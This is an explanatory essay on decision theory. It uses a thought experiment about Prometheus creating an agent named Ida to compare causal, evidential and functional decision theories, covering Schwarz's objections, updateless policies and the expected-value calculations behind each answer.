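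Schwarz separates the man's question from an engineer's. An engineer who wants her agent to do well over its whole life should consider which situations its way of deciding will get it into. She might well build one that refuses to pay blackmailers, since they would then seldom bother it. But what she has reason to build doesn't determine what her agent has reason to do once someone is blackmailing it. She also wouldn't need to make it follow functional decision theory, because she could give a causal decision-maker enough pride that it would rather be ruined than pay. Prometheus could likewise create an Ida who leaves Box A behind because she dislikes its colour.

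This explains well why a designer's reasons needn't be the agent's reasons. It is less effective against the claim that Ida's procedure helps explain her existence, because that claim is about what Prometheus's calculation depended on. A causal theorist can accept that explanation and object only to Ida counting it when she chooses. On this view, not all dependence is control. For example, the sun's position depends mathematically on the same equations as an astronomer's prediction of it, but nobody says that the prediction controls the sun.

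Schwarz also raises a technical problem for functional decision theory. If Ida's procedure is a fixed mathematical function that outputs "Box B only", it is mathematically impossible for it to output "both boxes" in the same situation, but she has to suppose that it does to compare her options. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction, so the supposition would imply both that Prometheus created her and that he didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for reasoning about such suppositions, but reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from unproved claims, some of which must be impossible.

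Prometheus seems able to reason about an impossible answer too. Before he finishes calculating, he can plan to create Ida if the answer is "Box B only" and Otto if it isn't, although one of these answers is impossible. But his plan works because he doesn't yet know the answer. Once he does, it is harder to say what the impossible one would have led to. Schwarz suggests avoiding this difficulty by supposing instead that one is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, since such agents could exist.

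### Choosing so as to have been created

Even someone who accepts functional reasoning about Newcomb's problem may find it absurd for Ida to give up $100 in order to have been created, since she already exists. In a comment on *You're in Newcomb's Box*, Aris Katsaris changes the options to horrible self-mutilation and a million dollars, with Prometheus creating only people he expects to choose mutilation. If Prometheus is right 99.99 per cent of the time, about 10,000 people will mutilate themselves for every one who takes the money. Katsaris would take the money, because he already exists and knows which kind of person he is.

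The reply is that Ida should choose a policy, a complete plan for what to do in every situation she might face, and should judge it without using the fact that she exists. Decision theorists call this being updateless. In *Partial Agency*, Demski says that an agent who does use what it has learned misses some ways to influence events, because it can't imagine the things it already knows turning out differently.

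Suppose Prometheus guesses correctly 99 per cent of the time, and Ida values existing at $1,000,000 and never existing at zero.

| | Judged as a policy, ignoring that she exists | Judged now, given that she exists |
|---|---|---|
| Take Box B only | 0.99 × 1,000,100 = 990,099 | 1,000,100 |
| Take both boxes | 0.01 × 1,000,200 = 10,002 | 1,000,200 |

In the middle column, the policy of taking both boxes does badly because Prometheus would probably have filed away the blueprint of anyone who followed it. The last column leaves out that risk, so taking both boxes is worth $100 more than taking one. Evidential theorists will use the last column, as causal theorists do, because Ida already knows she exists and her choice can't give her any further evidence about it.

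Policies have some appeal when the agent could have committed herself in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit yourself to something, it should be rational to act as though you had. A causal theorist who knew she was about to face two transparent boxes would commit herself to leaving the $1,000. But Ida could not have committed herself to anything before Prometheus's decision.

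The two cases also differ in what the agent stands to lose. Someone who would take the $1,000 from the transparent boxes usually finds one of them empty, and can regret being that sort of person. If Prometheus files a blueprint away, nobody exists to regret it. To count never existing as zero, Ida has to compare her life with a state she could never have been in. This makes the updateless reply less convincing for an agent who cares only about her own life than for one who cares about the world. If Ida wanted a hospital built and only she would build it, she could sensibly compare a world in which Prometheus creates her with one in which he doesn't.

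Schwarz gives an example in which such reasoning makes someone's life much worse. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, so it recommends having them. Schwarz concludes that people who follow causal decision theory would have much better lives in this case. The father used the same procedure as his son without foreseeing his son's choice, so a shared procedure can link an agent's decision to its creation even when its creator has no foresight.

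The post about Prometheus extends the argument to evolution, as if people should have many children because evolution made them for that. Several commenters reject this because evolution doesn't predict what anyone will decide or contain anything like a model of their reasoning. People's ancestors had children without working out whether their descendants would.

Prometheus's foresight can also influence Ida if she knows about it. If she follows functional decision theory, learning how he selected her gives her a reason to leave Box A behind. The post's author remarks that a designer might use this trick to create an AI that wants to do what its creators intended. The trick depends on the agent's reasoning about its designer, so it would fail with an agent who reasoned as Katsaris does, but a designer with good foresight would know which sort of agent she was building.

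### What is left for Ida to decide

Suppose Ida tells herself there is no point in thinking about the boxes, since Prometheus already knows what she will take. If she then grabs whatever is nearest, that excuse was part of how she decided, and Prometheus had to take it into account. His forecast can't replace her decision, because without a decision, or at least a grab, he would have had nothing to forecast.

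None of the three theories tells her to skip the decision. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that all of them recommend the act with the highest expected value and differ only in how the agent should imagine the world in which she performs it. The expected value of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome, if a) × U(outcome)

where U is how much the agent values an outcome and the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. The theories give different meanings to "if a":

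| Theory | When Ida imagines taking both boxes, what else changes? | What she should take |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Only what taking them would cause | Both |
| Evidential | Whatever taking them would be evidence about, given what she already knows | Both |
| Functional | Whatever depends on the output of her decision procedure, including Prometheus's forecast | Box B only, if she values existing enough |

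In each row, Ida has two options and takes the one she ranks higher. Causal and evidential theorists hold that her choice matters here only for how much money she gets. Functional theorists hold that it also matters for whether Prometheus creates her, which it would not if he had picked her blueprint at random.
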